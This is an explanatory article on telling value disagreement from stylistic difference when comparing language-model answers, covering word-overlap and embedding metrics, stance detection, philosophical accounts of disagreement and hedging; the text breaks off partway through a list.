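# Telling value disagreement from stylistic difference when comparing AI answers

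## How two answers are compared with a single score

An answer-comparison metric scores how alike two answers to the same question are. Researchers apply such metrics to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because even a modest test can produce thousands of free-text answers, which are impractical to compare by hand. Older metrics count shared words, while newer ones use a neural network to turn each answer into a list of numbers and then measure how close the two lists are. Several of the best-known metrics were developed to grade machine translations and summaries, where both texts should say the same thing and the grader only has to judge how well one of them does so.

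Two answers to a contested question can take opposite stances. A stance is the position an answer takes on a stated proposition, such as for, against or neutral. Two answers can also share a stance but differ in style (wording, tone, length or formatting). A single similarity score combines both kinds of difference.

### What the comparisons are for

Much of this work tests consistency, meaning whether a model gives the same answer when the question comes in other words. The tester writes several paraphrases of a question, collects an answer to each, scores every pair of answers and averages the scores. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, write this down in a general form. For *n* answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

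$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} s(y_i, y_j)$$

where *s* is whatever similarity function the tester plugs in. In the version that Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, *s* is 1 if the two outputs are identical and 0 if they are not. That is fine for one-word answers. For whole sentences it breaks down quickly: Raj and colleagues point out that "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" would count as inconsistent. Later work mostly kept the averaging and replaced *s*. When Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed the field, they found that consistency measures typically still come down to similarity scores for pairs of outputs, usually combined by a simple average. The number of pairs grows fast. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, collected ten answers to each prompt, which makes 45 pairs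 per prompt.

For example, in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) took 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from online discussions, including whether the virus can pass from mother to infant through breastfeeding and whether culling whole flocks is the best way to contain an outbreak. They asked each model every question 30 times in its original wording and 30 times in each of five rewordings. In one rewording they told the model to think step by step, and in another to start with a prior belief and update it with evidence. They found the 5,400 answers highly consistent.

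When a model has to choose between options, a tester can measure consistency without a text-similarity score by counting how often the choice changes. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) does this with clinical cases in which values conflict. It reports that three frontier models departed from their usual choice in fewer than 9% of trials after a rewording, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% when they were asked the identical question again. The rate rose sharply only when the experimenters reversed the values in the case, for instance by making a patient who preferred treatment A prefer treatment B. Free-text answers contain no such choice to count, so testers use similarity scores instead.

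Researchers also use these scores to test whether different models give the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". The average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the researchers concluded that models converge on similar ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how much convergence these figures show, reporting a median similarity of about 0.72 even between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas.

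Researchers also compare a model's answers with a reference, often something people wrote. *PHORECAST* (2025) scores a model's free-text responses to public health messages by their similarity to what real participants wrote. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, used questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They had a language model summarise the human replies to each question, treated the summary as the community's view, and measured how closely each of four models' answers matched it. Before scoring, they removed answers containing phrases such as "as an AI" to keep refusals to answer out of the averages, which excluded about 23% of the sampled questions.

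### Counting shared words

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a small case. Suppose the question is whether assisted dying should be legal, and there are four answers:

- Answer A: "This is a difficult question, but I think assisted dying should be legal."
- Answer B: "This is a difficult question, but I think assisted dying should be illegal."
- Answer C: "Yes. Terminally ill adults have the right to choose how they die."
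- Answer D: "This is a difficult question, and I don't take a position on assisted dying."

ROUGE is a family of word-overlap scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for grading summaries. Its simplest member, ROUGE-1, looks at single words. Let *m* be the number of words that two answers share, where each occurrence of a word can be matched only once. Precision is *m* divided by the length of the answer under test, and recall is *m* divided by the length of the answer it is compared with. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies nicely:

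$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{\text{words in first answer} + \text{words in second answer}}$$

If we ignore capitals and punctuation and count "don't" as one word, A has 13 words and D has 14. They share "this", "is", "a", "difficult", "question", "I", "assisted" and "dying". D contains "a" twice, but A contains it only once, so it counts as one match. This makes *m* 8 and the score 16/27, or 0.59. B shares 12 of its 13 words with A and scores 24/26, or 0.92. C shares no words with A and scores 0.

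BLEU adds word order. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, introduced it in 2002 as a cheap stand-in for human judges of machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, from single words up to runs of four. For each length, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Here too a reference word can be used up: Papineni and colleagues give the example of a "translation" consisting of the word "the" seven times, which without that rule would score 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat" and with it scores 2/7. The full formula is

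$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right)$$

The second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions. *BP* is a brevity penalty, which equals 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, where *c* is the candidate's length and *r* is the reference's. The penalty is needed because the two-word candidate "of the" gets perfect precision for single words and pairs against any reference containing that phrase.

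With A as the reference, B's four precisions are 12/13, 11/12, 10/11 and 9/10. They multiply to 9/13, and the fourth root of that is 0.91. D's precisions are 8/14, 5/13, 3/12 and 2/11, which give 0.32.

| Answer | Words shared with A | ROUGE-1 F1 against A | BLEU against A | Stance relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 0.92 | 0.91 | opposes |
| D | 8 | 0.59 | 0.32 | abstains |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | agrees |

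Ranking the answers by how closely their stance matches A's reverses the order. C agrees with A, D declines to take a side, and B says the opposite. Anyone reading the scores as a measure of agreement would conclude that A and B hold nearly identical views and that A and C have nothing in common.

BLEU's inventors built the score to rank translation systems over a whole test set, and they warned that scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgment. Low scores were normal even for good translations. On their test set of about 500 sentences, a human translator scored 0.35 against four reference translations and only 0.26 against two. The geometric mean also makes BLEU unreliable on short texts, because a candidate that shares no run of four words with the reference gets zero however many single words match. This is very common between two short answers but almost never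 happens over a large test set.

### Comparing embeddings

Cases like Answer C pushed researchers beyond word counts. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although the second is the paraphrase. To address this, the paper uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, or part of one, so that texts can be compared as points in space. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists.

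The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same. The result is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The angle depends on how a network arranges texts, so words with opposite meanings, such as "legal" and "illegal", don't necessarily score −1.

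BERTScore applies the cosine to tokens, the words or word pieces into which the network cuts a text. Each token gets its own embedding, which depends on the surrounding sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" and beside "loan". Every token in one text is then paired with its most similar token in the other, and the similarities are averaged. If the reference has the token embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_k$ and the candidate has $v_1, \dots, v_l$, then

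$$R = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j} \cos(u_i, v_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{j=1}^{l} \max_{i} \cos(u_i, v_j) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This is ROUGE-1 with partial credit. C can get some credit for matching "die" with "dying", or "right" with "legal". But the average treats all tokens alike, so the deciding word in B has only about a thirteenth of the weight. Zhang and colleagues offer an option to give rare words more weight, but rarity is a poor guide to whether the answer depends on a word.

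The alternative is to give each answer a single embedding and take the cosine between the two. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, do this by averaging the token embeddings. Averaging the raw network's output worked badly, so they first trained the network further on about a million sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. One statement entails another if its truth makes the other true, and contradicts it if its truth makes the other false. This training may push opposite claims apart to some degree, but its objective doesn't include the cosine. An extra layer, with adjustable weights of its own, predicts the label from the two embeddings and the difference between them. A network could therefore learn to recognise contradictions perfectly and still place contradictory sentences close together. How far apart A and B end up in practice has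 to be measured.

Both kinds of score depend on how they are scaled. BERTScore can in theory run from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that actual scores fall in a narrow range. They suggest rescaling each score to $(\text{score} - b)/(1 - b)$, where the baseline *b* is the average score of a million randomly paired sentences. If *b* were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50. Other conventions raise the figures. Dalla Pria and colleagues convert each cosine *S* to $(S+1)/2$, which lies between 0 and 1, so two texts with a raw cosine of 0 get 0.5. Their reported consistency of 0.93 to 0.97 corresponds to raw cosines of 0.86 to 0.94.

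Averaging can also raise the scores. For the reworded questions, Dalla Pria and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the 30 answers to each wording, then compared the five averages. For the unchanged questions, they compared single answers. GPT-5 scored higher on the reworded questions, which made its answers look more consistent across different wordings than across repeats of the same one. Averaging would produce at least part of that gap anyway, because random variation between single answers largely cancels out in a mean of 30.

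### Entailment models and judge models

Some methods use an entailment model, which classifies the relation between two texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral instead of measuring how close they are. Raj and colleagues used one as the function *s* in their consistency formula, and Krishnappa and colleagues ran one alongside BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and cosine similarity. Such a model should classify A and B as a contradiction, however many words they share.

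A judge model is a language model that labels, scores or compares other models' answers according to written instructions. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three judge models independently place short political answers on a five-point stance scale, and the median becomes the score. *VAL-Bench* (2025) uses a judge that reads two answers together and rates them from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement). It treats refusals separately, so someone would have to decide whether an answer like D counts as a refusal.

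## What counts as a disagreement in values

A judge model that rates how far two answers disagree needs a definition of disagreement. Two answers disagree in values when they differ in what they treat as good, permissible or more important. Comparing their stances isn't enough to detect this. Two answers can take opposite stances because they rely on different facts or use the same word for different things, and they can share a stance but have conflicting reasons for it.

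### Stance, topic and tone

Linguists treat stance as something people do in conversation. In "The Stance Triangle" (2007), John Du Bois argued that anyone who takes a stance simultaneously evaluates an object, positions themselves towards it, and aligns themselves with or against the other people talking about it. Van Naerssen (2018), in *Managing informal interaction*, illustrates this with a conversation about a film. Sophie asks two friends whether the new Star Wars is any good. Jasper calls it a waste of time, and Astrid answers that she "totally zoned out". Astrid doesn't comment on Jasper's opinion, but Sophie can tell that they agree because both have evaluated the same film. Alignment is usually a matter of degree, since people often agree only in part.

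When a tester collects two model answers separately, neither answer responds to the other. Like Sophie, the tester has to infer the alignment from the two evaluations. An answer-comparison metric is an attempt to automate that inference.

Computer scientists use a narrower definition. The most common version, given in *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (Reuver, Verberne and colleagues, 2021), is to decide whether a text's author is in favour of a given target, against it or neither. The target might be a person, a policy or a claim. This definition keeps Du Bois's evaluation and drops most of the rest, but people can apply it to thousands of texts. Their consistency depends on the topic. In one dataset that Reuver and colleagues describe, experts and crowdworkers agreed closely on arguments about school uniforms (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement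 and 0 is chance) and much less on the death penalty (0.58).

Reuver and colleagues also point out that the stance in a text may not be its author's, because writers quote other people. This matters for chatbots, which often describe what each side thinks. A chatbot that writes "supporters say that terminally ill people have a right to choose" is reporting a favourable stance without taking one.

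The meaning of "stance" varies a lot outside computer science. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, found 28 different usages in 19 studies. They suggest keeping the word for public statements of an evaluation and using "attitude" for the evaluation a person privately holds. In those terms, a metric applied to answers compares stances and doesn't measure whether a model has anything like a private attitude.

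Topic is fairly easy to separate from stance. The four answers in the earlier example are all about assisted dying, but they variously support legalisation, oppose it and decline to take a side. Sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, is harder to separate. The sentence "It is shameful that dying people have to beg for a way out" is entirely negative in tone but favours legalising assisted dying. If the target were the current ban instead, the same sentence would count as against, so the tester has to choose the target before labelling. A stance also doesn't need any emotion behind it. *Stance Detection* (2023) defines stance as how someone would answer a proposition, which fits a flat sentence like Answer A as well as an angry one.

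A text's tone can differ from its stance. In *Sentiment is Not Stance*, Bestvater and Monroe (2022) hand-labelled a random sample of 20,000 tweets about the 2017 Women's March, a protest against the incoming Trump administration, for both tone and stance. The correlation between the two was only 0.44. Of the 5,876 tweets with a negative tone, 3,723 (63%) approved of the march, so counting negative tweets as opposition would have misclassified most of them. One of the approving tweets warned Congress that it had no "blank check" to undo decades of progress.

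Their tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court are a more extreme case. Both sides were angry, and the correlation between tone and stance was 0.03. A classifier trained to recognise tone did so almost perfectly (F1 of 0.95) but was barely better than chance at telling supporters of the nomination from opponents.

Sometimes the text doesn't mention the target. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) gives the example "Romney will be a terrible president", posted during the 2012 US election, with Barack Obama as the target. The author probably favours Obama, but a reader needs to know that Romney was running against him to infer this. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) tested how much this matters by predicting stance from human labels of tone and of whether the opinion was about the target. Even with this perfect information, the F-score was at most 65 out of 100 when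 the opinion was about the target, and at most 29 when it was about something else.

Specialists can get this wrong too. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe two messages about the 2016 US election, one expressing sadness that Hillary Clinton lost and the other happiness that Donald Trump won, as having opposite tones but both favouring Clinton. The first does favour Clinton, but someone happy about Trump's victory presumably opposed her.

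### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

Correct stance labels don't explain why two answers differ. C. L. Stevenson's *Ethics and Language* (1944) distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true, for example about the date of someone's last visit. They disagree in attitude when one favours something the other opposes, so they can't both get what they want. In Stevenson's example, two people are planning to eat out. One suggests a restaurant with music, and the other doesn't feel like listening to music. They can agree on every fact about the restaurant and still disagree about where to go.

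Stevenson also required that at least one person have a motive to change, or at least question, the other's attitude. Answers collected separately don't meet that condition, so only his requirement that the attitudes be opposed applies to them.

He thought that moral arguments usually involve both kinds of disagreement. Attitudes often rest on beliefs, so people who settle the facts sometimes have nothing left to argue about. This suggests a test for two answers with opposite stances. If their verdicts would still differ when based on the same facts, at least part of the disagreement is about values.

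The test has limits. An answer rarely lists all the beliefs it depends on, so the tester has to guess or ask the model a follow-up question. Facts and values can't always be separated cleanly either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the example of the word "cruel", since calling a teacher cruel both describes and condemns the teacher's behavior. If one answer calls a ban on assisted dying cruel and another says it isn't, they might differ about how much patients suffer, whether that suffering justifies changing the law, or both.

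### Disputes that are only about words

Some disputes are about the meaning of words rather than facts or values. David Chalmers opens "Verbal Disputes" (2011) with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and the question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it. Two people can agree on everything that happened and still give different answers because they mean different things by "go round".

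Chalmers proposes testing whether a dispute is wholly verbal by barring the contested word and having both sides try to state their disagreement without it. If they find a sentence they still dispute, and that dispute is part of the original one, the original wasn't wholly verbal. If they can't find one, it probably was.

Suppose one model says that assisted dying should be legal and another says that it should be illegal. The tester avoids the phrase "assisted dying" and asks both models whether a doctor may switch off a ventilator at a patient's request, and then whether a doctor may give a lethal injection. Both say yes to the first question and no to the second. The first model was counting the withdrawal of treatment as assisted dying, and the second wasn't. A stance classifier would correctly label the original answers as opposed, but they show no disagreement in values. If the models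 had answered the injection question differently, their disagreement would have been real, and the tester would also know more precisely what it was about.

The method of barring a word and asking the models again is harder to apply to value words. Someone can replace "wrong" with "impermissible", and that with "something nobody should do", but eventually the substitutes run out. Chalmers thinks some disputes may be at bedrock, meaning that they are real even though nobody can restate them in more basic terms. Failing to find a substitute for "wrong" therefore doesn't prove that a moral dispute is verbal. The method also needs new answers, so a tester who has only a file of old ones can't use it.

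### Four hard cases

We can use these distinctions to say what an ideal metric should return. Each case below uses a pair of invented answers about assisted dying.

Two answers can reach the same verdict for opposed reasons. Asked whether assisted dying should be legal, one AI might say, "No. A life is not ours to end, whatever the patient wants." Another might say, "No. The patient's own wish is all that counts, and relatives can pressure sick people into it." The patient's wish is irrelevant in the first answer and decisive in the second, so a reliable safeguard against pressure would remove only the second answer's objection. The ideal metric should report agreement on the verdict and disagreement on values.

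Two answers can share a value and still reach opposed verdicts because they disagree about the facts. One answer is "Yes. Nobody should be pressured into dying, and independent checks prevent that." The other is "No. Nobody should be pressured into dying, and independent checks don't prevent that." Their stated reasons differ only on whether the checks work, which evidence from countries with such checks could in principle settle. The metric should report opposed verdicts, a shared value and a factual disagreement.

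Two answers can appeal to the same values and still disagree in values if they rank them differently. Suppose two answers on assisted dying both say that the patient's choice and the protection of vulnerable people matter, and that independent checks catch most but not all cases of pressure. One puts choice first and supports legalisation, while the other puts protection first and opposes it. More evidence wouldn't do much to settle this, because the answers differ over which value is more important. A metric that only lists the values in each answer would miss the disagreement, so a good metric should also compare their ranking.

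Two answers can agree on a general rule and differ on a particular case. For example, both may support letting competent adults who are dying get help to die. The tester then describes a man with advancing dementia who signed a request while he was well, and one model would grant it while the other wouldn't. The difference may be factual, about how much he still understands. It may be verbal, about what "competent" means, in which case Chalmers's test applies. Or it may be about values, if the models differ on whether a person's earlier wishes should bind them later, which the general rule doesn't address. The metric should return separate results for the rule and the case, and leave the question of values open until the models give their reasons.

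| Case | Verdict | Values accepted | Ranking of values | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, opposed reasons | agree | disagree | not comparable | no stated dispute |
| Shared values, different facts | disagree | agree | no stated dispute | disagree |
| Same values, different ranking | disagree | agree | disagree | agree |
| General agreement, different verdict on the case | agree on the rule, disagree on the case | unclear | unclear | unclear |

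A single score can't show how far two answers agree on both verdicts and values. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), a score for verdicts has to rank the pair with opposed reasons above the pair with different facts, while a score for values has to rank them the other way round. Averaging the two scores would give both pairs 0.5, which hides the difference between them. Each pattern in the table could have its own code number, but then a higher number would no longer mean more agreement.

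Which result matters depends on what the tester wants to know. The verdicts may be enough to find out whether two chatbots would give a voter the same advice on a referendum, but the tester also needs their values and factual assumptions to predict whether they would still agree after new evidence came out.

### Scoring agreement concept by concept

In *From Argumentation to Deliberation*, Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues (2025) try a finer-grained approach to find common ground between people on opposite sides of a debate. They represent each argument as a perspectivized stance vector, a list of its stances towards many concepts related to the debate. Each entry is −1 (against), 0 (neutral) or 1 (in favour).

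The researchers' main example is whether to ban animal hunting. One argument supports hunting for food, eating meat and sustainability, and opposes trophy hunting. The other supports sustainability, opposes both kinds of hunting, and is neutral on eating meat. An ordinary stance label would record only that the two arguments disagree about the ban. The vectors show that they agree on sustainability and trophy hunting but disagree on hunting for food. On eating meat they neither agree nor disagree, because the second argument takes no stance, and the researchers call this relation orthogonal.

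To choose the concepts, they match each sentence of an argument to entries in ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts and the links between them, and add the concepts that lie on the paths connecting those entries. For each concept they then calculate

$$f^{+} - f^{-}$$

where $f^{+}$ is the share of arguments for the proposal that bring up the concept and $f^{-}$ is the share of arguments against it that do. The concepts with the highest and lowest values, those most typical of each side, go into the vector. The main experiments used 100 concepts per issue. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then judged whether the writer of each argument would be negative, neutral or positive about each concept.

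Plenz and colleagues tried several ways of comparing the vectors. The most successful for disagreement uses the probability of each label instead of a firm choice. If the two arguments have probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$ of being against a concept, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ of being in favour, then

$$\text{agreement} = a_1 a_2 + f_1 f_2 \qquad \text{disagreement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|a_1 - a_2| + |f_1 - f_2|\right)$$

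Suppose one argument is 10% likely to be against hunting for food and 70% likely to be in favour, while the other is 80% likely to be against and 10% likely to be in favour. Agreement is 0.08 + 0.07, or 0.15, and disagreement is half of 0.7 + 0.6, or 0.65. Averaging over all the concepts gives scores for the whole pair. But if one argument is certainly neutral and the other certainly in favour, the formula gives a disagreement of 0.5, although under the researchers' own definition such a pair neither agrees nor disagrees.

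For the human comparison, three specialists in computational linguistics labelled 50 arguments on five issues, including the death penalty and school uniforms. They found 90% of the concepts relevant, but judged only 53% to be neither too broad nor too narrow. GPT-4o's labels for individual concepts were mediocre, with an average F1 of 50% across the three labels, against 38% for a simple baseline. It often marked neutral stances as negative.

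The specialists also judged 125 pairs of arguments from opposite sides, as a whole and concept by concept. The researchers scored the methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair with a given label scores higher than a randomly chosen pair without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Agreement | Orthogonal | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pair, best vector method for each label | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
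| Single concepts, best vector method | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Single concepts, GPT-4o reading both arguments | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The vectors did at least as well as asking GPT-4o to compare the two arguments directly, and they require far fewer model calls when there are many arguments. But partial agreement between opponents, which the method was built to find, was the hardest thing to detect.

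The labels behind the results for single concepts are also unreliable. On the one issue that all three specialists labelled, their agreement on these judgments was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though it was somewhat higher for disagreement alone (0.21). The other four issues had one annotator each. An AUC of 0.76 therefore shows that the vectors partly predict one person's judgment, and another specialist might well have judged differently. Agreement was much higher for stances towards concepts in single arguments (0.60) and for pairs as a whole (0.64), so the difficulty seems to come from asking whether two people would agree about a concept they haven't discussed with each other.

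In a much larger check, Plenz and colleagues tested whether the scores could separate same-side from opposite-side arguments across 326,836 pairs. The best AUC was 0.88, which is good, but the scores only recover the ordinary stance on the issue, which a single label per argument already gives.

Some of the concepts are more informative. Opponents of a hunting ban disagreed with one another about "control" and "pleasure", which suggests that they support hunting for different reasons. The common ground between the two sides was less informative, since it included opposition to poaching and "stabbing to death", which hardly anyone in the debate would defend.

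Of the four hard cases, the vectors handle opposed reasons best. The two answers against assisted dying would differ on a concept such as "the patient's choice", even though their verdicts match. When two answers share a value but reach opposed verdicts because they differ about the facts, both get −1 for "pressure on patients", and the vectors don't record that only one of them expects the checks to fail. When the verdicts are opposed because the answers rank the same values differently, both get 1 for "choice" and 1 for "protection", because the entries have no weights. In both cases, the vectors show the same values and opposed verdicts, so a tester couldn't tell a factual dispute from a difference in priorities. The man with dementia would probably not appear in the vectors, since the concepts are short, common phrases and his situation takes a sentence to describe.

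## Style, hedging and refusal, and when they express a value

A stance vector does not record an answer's wording. That is an advantage if wording is only style, but some wording also expresses values. Style is how an answer words its propositional content, which is the set of claims it makes. "Assisted dying should be legal" and "The law ought to permit assisted dying" have the same content but differ in style.

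### Frege on sense and tone

The German logician Gottlob Frege drew a classic version of this distinction in an 1892 essay, translated into English as *Sense and Reference* (Frege, 1948). He separates what an expression refers to from its sense, which is the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone who doesn't know this could believe a sentence about one and doubt the same sentence about the other. The sense of a whole statement is a thought, by which Frege meant something many people can share, not an event in one person's mind.

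Two expressions can refer to different things, or refer to the same thing but differ in sense. They can also share a sense and differ only in the images and feelings they call up. Frege included the "coloring and shading" of poetic language in this last kind of difference, and held that a good translation should differ from the original only in this way. The philosopher Michael Dummett later called this coloring "tone."

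Frege's best-known example compares "This dog howled the whole night" with "This cur howled the whole night". He believed that both sentences express the same thought, although "cur" is an insult. In *Frege's theory of sense*, Speaks (2005) explains that, by Frege's test, a word contributes to the thought only if it could affect whether the sentence is true. "Alfred has still not come" suggests that someone expects Alfred. If nobody does, the sentence is misleading, but that doesn't make it false.

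Dummett rejected Frege's theory of tone because he read it as reducing tone to private mental images. If tone were only that, no metric could measure it. Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege’s theory of colouring*, replies that Frege also appealed to common usage. Two readers may picture different animals when they read "cur", but the conventions of English make the word derogatory for both. Sander also separates purely aesthetic colouring from hints, which communicate something.

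A value metric can safely ignore the choice between "horse" and "steed", but wording that hints at an attitude is harder to dismiss. Suppose one answer about assisted dying describes a patient as "disabled and keen to live" and another as "disabled but keen to live". Both descriptions are true of the same patients, though the "but" hints that a disabled person's wish to live is surprising. Many readers would want a comparison of values to pick up that attitude.

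### Can a tester strip style away without loss?

The argument for removing style before comparing values goes like this:

1. An answer's content consists of the claims it makes.
2. Two answers disagree in values only if they make conflicting claims about what is good, permissible or more important.
3. Wording, tone, length and formatting can change while the claims stay the same.
4. A tester can therefore rewrite both answers in one plain style, compare the results, and lose no disagreement in values.

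Many of the features that make answers look different can be removed before the answers are compared. Bullet points, a cheerful greeting and a closing offer of further help usually have nothing to do with whether assisted dying should be legal. Removing them also helps in practice, since style can sway judge models.

Values can show up in word choice as well as in claims. Sander (2023), in *Towards a Fregean psycholinguistics*, discusses the word "welfare", which years of media imagery have tied to a racist stereotype in American politics. If someone says that welfare spending has fallen, it would be odd to reply "Wait a minute, Black people are not lazy", because the speaker hasn't claimed that they are. The word can still call up the stereotype. Sander takes this as a sign that such words trigger associations rather than carry a hidden claim. A plain rewrite could therefore remove or add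 an association even if it preserved every claim.

When one answer uses "assisted dying" and another uses "assisted suicide" for the same law, the choice may reflect a view of the practice, or the model may have copied the user's term. A tester can find out by asking the question once with each term. If the model keeps using "assisted suicide" when the question uses "assisted dying", the wording probably comes from the model and is worth recording.

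Warmth raises the same problem. Imagine that a user's mother has asked for help to die, and the user wants to know what the law requires. One answer lists only the legal criteria. Another lists the same criteria but first acknowledges how hard the past weeks must have been, which implies that the user's distress matters.

Warm words alone are poor evidence of regard. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how models refuse harmful requests, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found expressions of concern that arguably worked as accusations. One model refused to explain how to paralyse someone with a knife, then suggested professional help in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. The researchers' empathy label covers both this reply and real comfort. Warmth is better evidence of regard when it depends on the user's situation. If a model is just as warm when answering a question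 about printer settings, its warmth is a matter of style.

In *From Semantics to Style*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) note that most deep-learning work on changing a text's style counts as style whatever varies consistently within or between datasets, even if it affects meaning. Emotional tone is usually counted as style. In their own experiments, small networks trained to recognise sameness of meaning did much worse at recognising style, and they conclude that style is a separate dimension. But in some of their training data, they pair offensive sentences with inoffensive versions and treat the two as having the same content. That is reasonable for software that removes insults, but a value metric built on the same assumption would miss contempt.

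### Changing the style changes the content

The argument for stripping style also depends on being able to change an answer's style without changing anything else. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, tested how well instructions do this. They collected style instructions from 125 papers on conversational agents and kept 13 common adjectives, including "friendly", "professional", "expert" and "empathetic". Eight models then answered the same opening messages with and without an instruction such as "Please be friendly in your response."

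Longer answers can seem more expert or more helpful, so the researchers controlled for length. For each message, they averaged the lengths of five ordinary answers from the model and told it to aim for that number of words every time. A judge model then compared a styled answer with a neutral one and chose which was, for example, more professional. If the style instruction had no effect on professionalism, the styled answer should win about 50% of the time.

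The researchers ran all eight models on everyday conversation and on practical requests, giving 16 sets of results. Each set had 156 pairings of a requested quality with an unrequested one. On average, the win rate for the unrequested quality was 16.6 percentage points away from 50%. In 55.8% of pairings, the shift was both statistically significant and at least 10 points. Some of these shifts are unsurprising, since a friendly answer will often seem polite too. Others are less welcome, such as six of the eight models seeming less professional in everyday conversation when asked to be friendly. Friendly answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, won only 37.6% of 500 comparisons on professionalism.

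The effects aren't always symmetric. On practical requests, asking for expertise made answers seem more curious, but asking for curiosity made them seem less expert.

Cho and colleagues also examined how the text changed in two cases from one small Google model. Friendly answers gained reassurance, good wishes and offers of help. Expert answers gained mechanisms, alternatives and edge cases, which made the answers seem less efficient. Edge cases are content, so if a model adds one to an answer on assisted dying because a tester asked for an expert tone, a metric that compares claims will count a difference caused by a style instruction.

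To correct the side effects, the instruction either added the missing quality, as in "Please be friendly but professional", or ruled out an unwanted one. These changes moved the affected quality an average of 28.5 points in the intended direction, but also weakened the quality originally requested by 13.5 points.

The study didn't measure stance, so it doesn't show that a style instruction changes a model's stance. Its main numbers are one judge model's assessments of style. The models also wrote new answers instead of rewriting old ones, and a careful rewrite might change less. Still, a tester who has a model rewrite answers to neutralise their style should compare the claims before and after.

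### Three uses of the same hedge

A hedge weakens or qualifies a claim. Answer A from the earlier example contains two possible hedges: "This is a difficult question, but I think assisted dying should be legal." A reader can't tell from the text what either one does.

The hedges may reflect low confidence, in which case the answer leans towards legalisation but a good counterargument could change the verdict. They may also be a courtesy, since people soften firm opinions to avoid offending someone who might disagree, and models learn from text that people wrote. Or "difficult" may acknowledge a real consideration against legalisation, such as the risk that relatives will pressure a patient.

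A hedge such as "I think" is purely stylistic only when it is used out of courtesy. If a model would defend legalisation just as firmly without the phrase, deleting it removes no information about the model's values.

Low confidence is a property of an answer's position, but it isn't a value. Two answers can both favour legalisation, even if one does so only narrowly. It also matters whether the doubt is about a factual question, such as whether safeguards work, or a question of values, such as whether a patient's choice outweighs the protection of others. Sometimes doubt is correct. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, include 15 claims in their test set that look settled but are in dispute, and they regard well-calibrated uncertainty as the right response to these claims.

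A concession can reveal a value. One answer might say "It should be legal, though something is lost when a doctor ends a life," and another "It should be legal, and nothing is lost when a dying person chooses to go." Both reach the same verdict, but only the first treats the ending of a life as a loss even when the patient wants it. A tester who removes the "though" clause as a hedge will miss this disagreement.

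Follow-up questions can help to separate the three. The tester can ask how likely the model is to change its verdict, and whether the best opposing argument still has any weight after the verdict. The tester can also ask for the same verdict in a private note that nobody will take offence at, and if the hedge disappears there, it was probably politeness.

### Counting hedged views as stances

Liu and Ren avoid deleting hedges altogether. Their measure, stance content density, is the share of an answer's substantive sentences that express the model's own view. Two judge models sort each sentence into one of three classes:

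- fact, which includes reports of what other people think
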